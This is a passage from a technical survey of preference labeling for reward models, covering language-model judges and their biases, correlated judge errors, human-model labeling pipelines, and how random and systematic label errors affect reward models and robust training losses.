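The simplest change is to train on vote shares instead of winners. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts a tie as half a vote for each side, so two votes for A, one for B and one tie become a label of 62.5% for A.

Most existing preference data has only one label per pair. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) therefore had Llama-3 70B label each training pair ten times, and trained the reward model to score the two responses further apart the more those labels agreed. A 10–0 vote adds a margin of 1, a 7–3 vote adds 0.4 and a 5–5 vote adds nothing. To test the method, they had three people estimate how many out of ten users would prefer each response. On 106 prompts with several good answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63. It stayed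 at 0.80 on prompts with one right answer. The improvement is small, and asking one model ten times is a doubtful substitute for asking ten people.

Halpern and colleagues train several reward models and weight them so that their votes match people's. If 70% of annotators prefer a response, then models with 70% of the total weight should too. They train each new model mainly on the pairs where the existing models' weighted vote is furthest from the annotators', and they don't need to know who gave which label. On MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and two other datasets, two to four models matched the votes better than any single model that always picks the majority's choice. This is a weak comparison, because such a model treats a 70–30 split as 100–0, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict 70% with a score gap of 0.85. But with several reward models, developers can use each one to train a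 separate policy with a consistent point of view. A chatbot could then show several answers, let the user choose a policy, or pick one at random.

A single bell curve can't represent two opposing groups of annotators. If half give a response the lowest rating and half the highest, the curve peaks in the middle, at a rating nobody gave. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses distributions that can have several peaks, and finds that multiple peaks become more common as annotators' ratings diverge.

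*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) instead estimates each person's reward model as a blend of a few shared ones, which takes only a few comparisons per person, and combines the results with an explicit voting rule. The choice of rule affects which answers the model learns to give. In the earlier example, the maximal lotteries that *Jackpot!* proposes would always choose A, because a majority prefers it to each alternative. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) aims to give groups influence in proportion to their size, which would ideally mean choosing A 55% of the time and B 45%. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even a method that considers many views can train the model towards one answer when several were acceptable.

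Most of these methods need several labels per pair, and the personalized ones also need a record of who gave each label. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) calls on developers to publish every annotator's labels. It compares this to a court recording dissenting opinions alongside its one binding ruling, so that later judges can use them.

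## When a language model does the labeling

Collecting several labels per pair is expensive if people do all the work. *Skywork-Reward-V2* puts the cost of a human label at $0.10 to $0.70 and estimates that a language model's label often costs a tenth or a hundredth as much. A model also doesn't get tired, and if it receives each pair in a separate request, its context doesn't fill up with earlier pairs. But it can misread a vague instruction, favor irrelevant features or change its answer, and other models often make the same mistakes.

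### How a model labels a pair

A developer sends a language model an instruction, the user's prompt and two responses, and asks which response is better. Researchers call a model in this role a judge. The instruction used in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) lists six criteria, including accuracy and helpfulness, and tells the judge to disregard the responses' order and length and the assistants' names. The judge writes a short explanation that ends in a verdict. A developer can also ask several times, swap the order of the responses or ask several models, and take the majority answer.

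"Helpfulness" is no better defined for a model than for a person, and a model's labels can also depend on how the request is worded. *JudgeSense* (2026) gave 25 language-model judges the same requests in different words. Rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks, even after accounting for how often each judge gave different answers to an identical request. The drop was 0.181 on a task with graded labels and no more than 0.057 on the others.

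### Position, length and repetition

A judge with no position bias picks the first response half the time when it sees every pair in both orders. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges this way on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that experts had compared. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.2 percentage points away from an even split, GPT-5.4 was 8.3 and Qwen 3 8B was 19.2. Consistency checks don't reveal this bias, because a judge can favor the same position every time. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had two of the strongest position biases but gave almost the same verdicts when the researchers repeated the test.

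The problem has shrunk. In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues found that five judges from that year, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, almost never changed their verdicts when the responses switched places.

With older or cheaper judges, a developer can show the judge each pair of responses in both orders and set aside the pairs on which its verdict changes. The judge is right in only one order on those pairs, so its accuracy on them averages 50%. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) found that on the pairs where the verdict stayed the same, four judges' first verdicts matched the reference answer 60–69% of the time, so roughly a third were still wrong.

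The evidence on whether language-model judges favor longer responses is harder to interpret. Norman and colleagues report a correlation below 0.011 between length and verdict for every judge. But with 2,391 comparisons, chance should typically produce correlations of about 0.02, so values this small for every judge may have more to do with how they were calculated than with how the judges behaved. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), the longer response won 53.7% of about 149,000 comparisons derived from models' rankings. That is at most a mild preference for length, because some of the longer responses were probably better.

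Lukassen and colleagues tested the effect of length directly by padding the better response with needless text, which changed some verdicts for all five of the 2026 judges. However, both responses in these pairs reached the correct answer, and the better one was only clearer and more coherent, an advantage the padding may have removed.

Style can matter much more for cheap judges. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing text and cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 judges. Rewriting the better response in an emotional tone, such as sad or angry, cut a typical typed decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. The tests didn't cover judges' preference for their own writing, which earlier studies had found, because typed decision models don't write answers. This preference is a particular concern when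 a model labels responses from its own model family.

Judges can also give different verdicts when they are run again on the same input. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of MT-Bench cases. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), one judge changed about 2.9% of its verdicts even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's output. Different settings probably explain part of the gap between these results. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges repeated over 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0 but as few as 70% at temperature 1. Taking the majority verdict over repeated runs reduces only this random error.

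### Why more votes add little

Suppose five judges are each right 80% of the time. If they make mistakes independently, their majority is right 94% of the time. Now suppose that on half of the pairs, all five respond to the same feature, such as a confident tone, and reach the same verdict, which is still right 80% of the time. The majority is then right only 87% of the time. Nine judges would reach 89%, and adding more could not raise it above 90%.

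To measure this overlap, researchers mark each verdict 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and calculate the correlation between two judges' marks. The average over all pairs of judges, ρ, is 0.5 in this example. The average of *n* marks then varies (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n* times as much as a single mark, measured by variance, which gives an effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

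Five judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 5/3, or about 1.7, independent votes. Adding more judges raises that number toward 1 divided by the correlation, which is 2 here, but never above it.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to models from seven families. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared small open models with some of the strongest commercial ones, and *SynthAVE* (2026) used it for e-commerce labels:

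| Study | Judges | Task | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli | The same 9 models | Choosing the better response | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models with 2 prompts each | Choosing the better response | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Choosing the better response | 0.56 | 1.4 |
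| *SynthAVE* | 21 judge configurations | E-commerce labels | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Unanimous verdicts are weaker evidence than they seem. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 of 1,000 sentence items, but their verdict differed from that of the majority of 100 people on 9.1% of those. If the judges' errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. Some of the items on which the judges and the majority differed may have no clear answer.

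More complex ways of combining the judges' votes barely help. On the sentence task, the Dawid–Skene model was right 70.7% of the time and a simple majority vote 72.0%. On the preference task, both scored 92.7%, while the best single judge scored 95.5%. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and reduced the effective number of votes on the sentence task from 2.2 to 1.9.

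It is less clear whether using models from different companies helps. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, but Kohli found a gap of only 0.05. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between strong models from the same company and from different ones. Adding five small open models to six strong ones doubled the effective votes (a measure of how much independent evidence a panel provides) from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority vote of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

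The high correlation among the strongest judges may partly come from mistakes in the benchmark. Suppose 4% of the reference labels are wrong, and the judges are independently right 96% of the time. Each judge will appear right 92% of the time, about the average that Hossain and colleagues report for these three, and their apparent errors will have a correlation of 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels barely changed the correlation among the small open models, but those models make so many mistakes of their own that a few bad labels matter much less.

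Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the sentence tasks, about twice as many as the nine models' labels. The comparison favors people because the majority of those same ten labels defines the right answer.

### How Skywork-Reward-V2 combined people and models

The Skywork team started with 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and selected 26 million for training. Fewer than 20 trained annotators, later joined by some of the researchers, worked on the project for about nine months. At the reported rate of 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, they would have produced roughly 100,000. Models did the rest, in a process that began with four steps:

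1. Language models describe each pair, including the type of task, how objective and controversial it is, and what a good answer needs. They also write a guideline for judging it.
2. People check these notes and label a "gold" set. They may use search engines and language models, but must make the final decision themselves.
3. The researchers train a reward model on model-labeled pairs and test it on the gold set. They then look for new pairs that resemble the ones it got wrong or was unsure about.
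4. Several language models label the new pairs, with up to eight similar human-labeled pairs in the prompt as examples. Each model answers more than once, and the researchers combine the answers.

Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. Reward models and language models then filtered the remaining millions without any new human labels.

To compare ways of labeling, the researchers relabeled the gold set. The table shows how often each method matched the set's original human labels. The first column covers pairs with a fairly clear answer, and the second covers pairs on which people could reasonably disagree:

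| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Models only | 75% | 63% |
| People without language model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Models and people | 87% | 77% |
| Models and people, with similar labeled examples | 93% | 84% |

Skywork's annotators set the reference labels with the help of search engines and language models. The table therefore measures how well each method reproduces that team's judgments, and the combined methods have an advantage because they most resemble the process that produced the labels. The same team also labeled the examples in the last row, so some of the improvement may come from learning the team's habits. The basic combination scored six points higher than people working without language models on objective pairs, but only one point higher on subjective pairs.

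Human labels also improved the reward model. In a one-round test, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised its average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. After eight rounds, the score was 79.0 with human guidance and 74.2 without it. Many of the labeling models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were from 2024 or early 2025, and the researchers couldn't afford to use the newest reasoning models at scale. Stronger labeling models might need less human help.

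### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

A high agreement rate doesn't show that a model is as good as a person, partly because people disagree with each other too. The rate also depends on what researchers count. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the MT-Bench experts 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was 0.51. With two equally common labels, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70. Much of the gap probably comes from ties, which the agreement rate left out.

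Recent tests compare the model with individual annotators. In one, proposed by Calderon, Reichart and Dror in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), researchers leave out one annotator at a time and check whether the model agrees with the others about as well as that person does. They allow the model to do slightly worse because it is cheaper. If it passes for at least half of the annotators, they consider the replacement justified.

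This test requires the same people to label every item, which rarely happens with preference data. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a random set of items and three human labels for each, replaces one of the three with the model's label, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha before and after the replacement. The model passes if disagreement (one minus alpha) rises by no more than 10% in at least 95% of the draws.

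On MultiPref, agreement among people, measured by alpha, was 0.28, so a model could lower it to about 0.21 and still pass. Alpha averaged 0.33 with a label from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.12 with one from Llama-3.1-8B. Across 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 cases. That rose to 95 when each model used whichever prompting method worked best, although choosing the method after seeing the results makes passing easier. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task. About 100 items were often enough for a model to pass.

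In one dataset of photographs with known answers, nine combinations of model and prompting method were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. Using the test on chatbot responses requires assuming that people's shared judgment is the right standard. If crowd workers prefer responses with broken links, a model that checks the links may fail, while a model that also misses the broken links may pass. A chatbot will also pass more easily if some of the workers secretly copied its answers.

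The annotators must also agree with each other to some degree. In simulations, a model that answered at random could pass when their agreement (alpha) was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

The test can also hide differences between groups. On the chatbot safety judgments in DICES-350, four models passed when the researchers pooled all the annotators, but only one of them passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx annotators. The models could represent that group poorly, or the group could have been too small to provide enough data for them to pass.

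Finally, the test replaces only one of three human labels. A model that passes may be a good third annotator alongside two people, but three similar models could share most of their errors, and this test wouldn't detect that.

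## What labeling errors do to the reward model

Every preference dataset contains some labels that mark the wrong response as better, whether people or language models supplied them. The effect of these errors on the reward model depends on which labels are wrong as well as how many. Random errors make the reward model less confident but usually don't change how it ranks responses, while systematic errors can change the ranking.

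### Random flips shrink the score gaps

Suppose response 1 would beat response 2 with probability *p* if nobody made a slip, and a random share *e* of the labels then name the other response. Response 1 wins a label if the annotator preferred it and the label is intact, or if the annotator preferred response 2 and the label is flipped:

$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

The reward model learns from *q*, not *p*. A true score gap of 2 means that *p* is 0.88. With 20% of labels flipped, *q* is 0.73, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns 73% into a gap of 0.99. Even a response that everyone prefers wins only 80% of the labels, which implies a gap of 1.39. The table shows the gap that the labels imply at three flip rates:

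| True gap | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 2.14 | 1.36 | 0.40 |
| Unlimited | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.41 |

Large gaps shrink the most. With 20% of labels flipped, a gap that should be five times as large as another is only 2.4 times as large. A reward model could therefore learn that a dangerous mistake is only somewhat worse than clumsy wording.

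The limit of 1.39 applies to each pair on its own, but scores also have to be consistent across pairs, which can push some gaps above the limit. If A is 2 points better than B, B is 2 points better than C, and the three pairs have the same number of labels, the best-fitting scores put A 1.58 points above C and only 0.79 above B.

The order stays the same as long as *e* is below one half, because *q* is then above 50% exactly when *p* is. Above one half, the order reverses. Smaller gaps take more labels to detect, however. For a weak preference, the number needed is proportional to 1/(1 − 2*e*)², so it takes about 2.8 times as many labels at a flip rate of 20% as it would with no flips, 6 times as many at 30% and 25 times as many at 40%.

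### How a shortcut becomes a length bonus

Suppose 30% of annotators always pick the longer response, while the rest pick the better one 90% of the time. When the shorter response is better, it gets 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%, of the votes. When the longer response is better, it gets that 63% plus the other 30%, for a total of 93%.

The Bradley–Terry formula turns these shares into gaps of 0.53 and 2.59. If *g* is the reward for being better and *b* is the reward for being longer, then

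$$g - b = 0.53, \qquad g + b = 2.59$$

so *g* is 1.56 and *b* is 1.03. The reward model gives the longer response a bonus of about one point. If two responses are equally good, it predicts that 74% of people will choose the longer one.

If the same 30% of annotators chose labels by coin toss instead, 22% of the labels would still be wrong, but the reward model would learn a gap of 1.27 and no length bonus.

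On harder pairs, the shortcut can reverse the order. If 30% of annotators always pick the longer response and the careful annotators are right only 60% of the time, a shorter, better response gets just 42% of the votes. For it to win, the careful annotators have to be right more than 71% of the time. Overall, 43% of the labels on these hard pairs are wrong, but the figure is 58% on the pairs where the shorter response is better. To preserve the correct order, the flip rate therefore has to be below one half for each kind of pair, not just on average.

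If the same annotators labeled the test set, a reward model that always chose the longer response would match 65% of the labels on the hard pairs, compared with 57% for one that always chose the better response.

When annotators share a preference for longer responses, their biases toward the two responses being compared no longer balance out, which violates one of the conditions Sun and colleagues set out for the Bradley–Terry formula.

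### Experiments that flip labels on purpose

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) tested the effect of random errors by flipping labels in four public datasets, using four language models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of the labels flipped, the reward models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy.

These percentages make the losses look smaller than they are. If a model's peak accuracy was 70%, random guessing would score 71% of that peak, and retaining 78.9%, the lowest figure, would mean an accuracy of 55%. The 78.9% came from Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. In most of the other cases, the models kept over 90% of their peak accuracy, which is better evidence that they could still rank responses.

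The reward models' confidence changed more than their accuracy. As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, the predicted probabilities gathered around 50%. This barely affects accuracy, which depends only on which response scores higher. With 30% of labels flipped, a 2-point gap between two responses' scores shrinks to 0.63, but the model's choice still counts as correct. Accuracy falls mainly when the gaps become too small for the model to learn from the available data.

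On one dataset, calibration error (the average difference between a model's stated probabilities and the actual frequencies) fell from 0.183 to 0.086. Lower error is normally better, but Shen and colleagues point out that a model that always predicts the average, here 50%, would have zero calibration error and still be useless for choosing between responses.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found a similar pattern on Anthropic's dataset. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, and a model called DeBERTa stayed above 61% accuracy with up to 30% swapped. The average score gap shrank steadily as more labels were swapped. A developer who monitored only accuracy would probably miss the damage at 10%.

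The same experiment found that random errors can strengthen the link between length and score. The correlation was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.39 with half of them swapped, although the two figures may come from different types of correlation. With half the labels swapped, they contain no information about quality or length, so the link must come from the model or its training. The scores are also very close together at that point, so even a slight effect of length can determine their order.

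Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, replaced labels instead of flipping them. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2's seven-point preference scale, using a method that learns how large a score gap corresponds to each label. They then replaced some labels with random points on the scale. A random label favors the right response as often as the wrong one, so replacing half of the labels weakens the evidence about as much as flipping a quarter. The table gives the accuracy on two tests of reward models, in percent:

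| Labels replaced | Roughly equivalent flip rate | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3 | 65.4 |
| 25% | 12.5% | 80.4 | 65.5 |
| 50% | 25% | 75.7 | 62.9 |
| 75% | 37.5% | 72.2 | 59.7 |
| 100% | 50% | 53.2 | 45.2 |

The averages fall gradually until no real labels remain, but scores in individual categories are less regular. Accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions was 80.4% with the original labels, 61.9% with half of them replaced and 72.4% with three-quarters replaced, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

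Afsharrad and colleagues also tested what they call systematic shift noise, which moves a label one step up or down the scale. Accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, even when they shifted every label. They conclude that the method can absorb systematic biases, but the shifts were equally likely to go up or down, so they had no overall direction. A single step also can't reverse a preference, because the scale has a tie in the middle. The test covers annotators who are imprecise about how strongly they prefer a response, but not annotators who favor long responses.

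### A third of the labels wrong, with little distortion

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias tested a different kind of random error in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026). They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the source of true scores and generated 300,000 comparisons from 1,000 prompts. In one version of the data, the response with the higher true score always won. In the other, they drew each label at random, using probabilities from the Bradley–Terry formula, and 33.6% of the labels differed from the first version.

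These errors are much less harmful than the same number of uniform flips. Under the formula, errors become rarer as the score gap grows, so most of them fall on pairs where the choice matters little. The reward model's loss also accounts for errors of this kind, so with enough data the model can still learn a gap of 2 correctly. Flipping 33.6% of labels uniformly would shrink the learned gap to 0.51.

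Aouad and colleagues trained small reward models on growing amounts of each version. They used each model to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to new prompts, then measured how much the true score improved. With perfect labels, the best improvement grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each doubling of the data helped less than the one before. This curve explained 99% of the variation for both the 0.6-billion-parameter and the 1.7-billion-parameter model. With noisy labels, it explained 95% and 96%.

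This comparison concerns only the shape of the curve. A good fit doesn't show how much the errors reduced the improvement, because a curve can keep its shape and still be lower. The data were also too noisy to determine the exact shape. For the smaller model, a plain logarithm fit slightly better than the square root of the logarithm.

### Why these tests say little about systematic error

Random flips give the reward model no false pattern to learn, so a model can pass these tests and still learn from real annotators to favor longer responses. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared random flips with flips that favored shorter responses, training Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dataset with each. Dr.DPO, a variant of DPO designed to resist labeling errors, did worse than ordinary DPO at length-based flip rates of 20% and above.

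Real errors also tend to cluster. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that complex or ambiguous prompts attract more disagreement, and estimates that error rates in public datasets range from very low to nearly 50%. Some of these apparent errors are probably legitimate differences of opinion.

A dataset's original errors also affect the results of experiments that flip labels. If 20% of the labels were already wrong, flipping a random 30% of all labels corrects some errors and introduces others, leaving 38% wrong. Shen and colleagues suggest that existing errors may explain why models trained on Anthropic's dataset lost confidence faster than models trained on some others.

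### Separating intended features from accidental ones

To find a length bonus or a similar bias, researchers have to examine what the reward model rewards. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti et al., 2025) divided the features of a response into targets, which developers want the model to learn, and "spoilers", which it may learn by accident. The study used Anthropic's dataset, with helpfulness and harmlessness as the targets and 17 spoilers, including eloquence and positive sentiment. GPT-4 Turbo recorded which features each text had.

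They then estimated how much each feature adds to the score:

$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau\, t(\tau) + \varepsilon$$

Here *t*(τ) is 1 if text *t* has feature τ and 0 if it doesn't. The term α is a baseline for each pair, so the estimate compares two responses to the same prompt. The coefficient β, which Revel and colleagues call the feature imprint, is the difference in score between otherwise similar texts with and without the feature. In the example of annotators who always pick the longer response, the imprint of being longer would be about 1.0.

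A reward model with a positive imprint may have picked up the preference before it was trained on the labels, so Revel and colleagues compared two reward models from the OpenAssistant project, one trained only on other datasets and the other on those datasets plus Anthropic's. The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 in the first model and 2.09 in the second, and the imprint of eloquence was 1.40 and 0.81, respectively. Training on Anthropic's data apparently taught the second model to reward harmlessness. The first model already rewarded eloquence, and adding Anthropic's labels reduced that reward.

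In 26% of the pairs, the second model still gave the higher score to the response that humans had rejected. In 8% of all pairs, the first model had agreed with the human label and the second didn't. The 26% measures how often the model and the labels disagree, not how many labels are wrong or how many mistakes the model makes. If crowd workers were right about three-quarters of the time, as the 63% agreement rate for this dataset might suggest, even a perfect reward model would disagree with about a quarter of their labels.

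GPT-4 Turbo's judgments suggest that some labels were wrong. It agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where both reward models also agreed with the label, but on only 34% of those where both disagreed with it. However, these rates apparently exclude the 73% of all pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo and the reward models may also share a bias that people don't have.

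Revel and colleagues also had a language model rewrite a random 1% of the pairs in a different style while keeping their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. Sentiment was the only tracked feature with a statistically significant effect. The odds that the reward model switched to favoring the rejected response were 13% higher when the preferred response became less positive, and 12% higher when the rejected one became more positive. These effects are small, but because the meaning was supposed to stay the same, they are better evidence of an accidental preference for positive sentiment than a correlation in the original data would be.

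The method covers only the features on its list, so it can't find a spoiler that nobody thought to include, and it may attribute the effect of an unlisted feature to a listed one. If eloquent responses are also more accurate, and accuracy isn't on the list, the imprint of eloquence will include some of the reward for accuracy. Revel and colleagues acknowledge that some feature labels change when a different language model supplies them. The researcher also decides what counts as accidental. Refusing a request, for example, isn't one of the two targets, but many developers would want a reward model to favor it in some cases.

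### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

Instead of looking for errors, developers can use a training loss that allows for them. Robust DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024, assumes that every label has the same known chance *e* of being flipped. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l) - e\,\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)}{1-2e}$$

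The first term is the ordinary DPO loss for the label as given, and the second is the loss with the label reversed. To see why this works, let *a* be the loss for the correct label and *b* the loss for the wrong one. The label is correct with probability 1 − *e*, so the average is

$$\frac{(1-e)\big[(1-e)a - eb\big] + e\big[(1-e)b - ea\big]}{1-2e} = \frac{(1-e)^2 - e^2}{1-2e}\,a = a$$

The terms in *b* cancel, leaving the loss that perfect labels would have given. But the correction works only on average, and it gives each label more influence. At a flip rate of 20%, the loss for one label is 1.33 times its ordinary loss minus 0.33 times the reversed loss. At 40%, the factors are 3 and 2, so a few flipped labels can have a large effect. At 50%, the correction is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

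Overestimating the flip rate can be worse than ignoring it. Suppose the true rate is 10% but the developer assumes 20%. A response with a true lead of 2 points wins 80.5% of the labels, which is above the 80% maximum that a 20% flip rate allows. Widening the gap between the two responses' scores then always lowers the loss, so the loss sets no limit on the gap. The guide gives 5% to 20% as the typical range, but developers rarely know the rate for their own data, and it is unlikely to be the same for every pair.

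### Losses that don't need the flip rate

A symmetric loss avoids the need to know the rate. If *z* is the score gap in favor of the labeled winner, a loss ℓ is symmetric when

$$\ell(z) + \ell(-z) = K$$

for some constant *K*. One example is the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^*z*), for which *K* is 1. With a flip rate of *e*, the average loss becomes

$$(1-e)\,\ell(z) + e\,\ell(-z) = (1-2e)\,\ell(z) + eK$$

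Flipped labels only rescale the sigmoid loss and add a constant, so the scores that minimize it stay the same. The sigmoid loss also limits the influence of each wrong label. If the model scores one response 5 points above another and a flipped label prefers the lower-scored one, that label adds 5.0 to the ordinary loss but only 0.99 to the sigmoid loss.

In exchange, the reward model loses information about how strong a preference is. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that symmetric losses can preserve the order of responses but not the exact rewards. With the sigmoid loss, for example, if a response wins more than half of the votes, widening the reward gap in its favor always lowers the average loss, whether it wins 51% or 99%. A flexible enough model would therefore treat a nearly even split in taste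 like a unanimous vote.

Nishimori and colleagues also extend the result to asymmetric noise, in which the error rate depends on whether the first or the second response is better. Swapping the two responses reverses the label without changing its meaning, so shuffling the order combines the two error rates into one. In their example, the first response is better in 80% of pairs, and annotators label all of those correctly but mislabel half of the others. After shuffling, the error rate is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%.

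Like randomizing the sides during labeling, this handles annotators who favor one side of the screen, but not those who favor something in the text. Nishimori and colleagues suggest that it also covers an annotator who prefers GPT-4's responses to GPT-3's regardless of quality. That seems too strong, because the reward model can still recognize GPT-4's style after shuffling. The hard pairs in the length example have the same problem. The shorter, better response wins 42% of the votes there, so a symmetric loss will also favor the longer one. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes errors don't depend on the particular pair, and that real errors often do.

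To test the losses, Nishimori and colleagues trained Llama-3.2 3B-Instruct on 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets after flipping some of the labels at random. GPT-4o-mini then compared the trained model's responses with reference responses. The table shows how often the trained model won, in percent:

| Dataset | Loss | No flips | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ordinary DPO | 84.5 | 81.8 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
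| Anthropic | Robust DPO | 84.4 | 81.6 | 81.0 | 79.7 |
| Anthropic | Sigmoid | 85.8 | 84.4 | 83.9 | 82.1 |
| UltraFeedback | Ordinary DPO | 60.3 | 58.3 | 57.0 | 55.5 |
| UltraFeedback | Robust DPO | 60.4 | 58.1 | 56.6 | 55.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Sigmoid | 63.3 | 63.5 | 62.8 | 60.7 |

Robust DPO did no better than ordinary DPO, even with the true flip rate. The sigmoid loss did better throughout, but part of its advantage was unrelated to the added flips. On UltraFeedback, it was 3.0 points ahead with no added flips and 5.2 points ahead at a 40% flip rate. The 2.2-point increase is a better measure of its resistance to random flips than the full 5.2 points.

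The benefit was much larger in an experiment with pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit was more likely to be labeled the winner. With 30% of labels flipped, the ordinary loss reached 66.2% accuracy and the sigmoid loss reached 80.9%. The digit model trained on its 10,000 pairs a hundred times, while the language models trained on theirs once, so it had many more chances to memorize wrong labels. Developers who train for a single pass may gain less from a robust loss.

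### Estimating a flip rate for each pair

Flip rates can also vary from pair to pair. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give each pair *x* its own rate ε and minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,p + \varepsilon_x\,(1-p)\big]$$

where *p* is the model's probability for the labeled winner. This is the Crowd-BT formula with reliability attached to the pair instead of the annotator, so it can also ignore or reverse a label. A second, much simpler model predicts the rate from the responses' lengths, how likely the language model is to write them and how far apart it scores them. The two models train in turns.

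With one label per pair, the method has to distinguish flipped labels from close calls. If 60% of labels on similar pairs favor one response, people may be nearly indifferent, or they may strongly prefer it and 40% of the labels may be wrong. Xu and colleagues prove that the language model will learn the right preferences if the estimated flip rates are right, and that the estimates will converge to the right values if the language model's predictions are right. Neither result guarantees success if both start out wrong. In experiments with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was 97–99% when the flip model had an initial training period and 77–85% when it didn't.

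The main experiments used Pythia-1B and flips that depended on features of the pairs. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy on clean test labels changed as follows:

| Dataset | DPO, no flips | DPO, 40% flipped | New method, no flips | New method, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 68.2% | 51.9% | 73.1% | 70.8% |
| HH Golden | 98.9% | 58.6% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

DPO did so badly because these flips weren't spread evenly. Xu and colleagues flipped the pairs that their simulation rated most likely to be mislabeled, so certain kinds of pairs had almost all of their labels reversed, even though the average flip rate was below one half. A model that learned the wrong order on the flipped 40% of pairs and the right order on the rest would score about 60% on HH Golden, close to DPO's actual result.

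The simulation also favored the new method because the flips followed simple features of the kind that its flip model uses. The model's estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the simulated rates. *PLC-DPO* (2026), which also estimates a flip probability for each pair, shows how much harder random flips are to identify. With 20% of labels flipped, its average estimate was 0.473 for flipped pairs and 0.197 for the others. Unflipped pairs were four times as common, so they accounted for about 62% of the total estimated flips. Some of their labels may have been wrong to begin with, since a separate reward model disagreed with 22.9% of labels in an unaltered sample.

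Estimating a flip rate for each pair still wouldn't remove the length bonus in the earlier example. Xu and colleagues' features include how much the two responses differ in length, but not which one is longer. Their method can learn that labels are unreliable when lengths differ a lot, but it must assign the same flip rate to a vote for the shorter response as to a vote for the longer one.

If the developer knows who supplied each label, reliability weights could reduce the influence of the annotators who always pick the longer response. The developer could also add a length term to the formula for annotators' choices during training and leave it out when scoring responses, but this would remove any credit that longer responses deserve for being more complete. To estimate how much of the length bonus to remove, the developer would need some pairs for which experts had checked whether the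 longer response was better.

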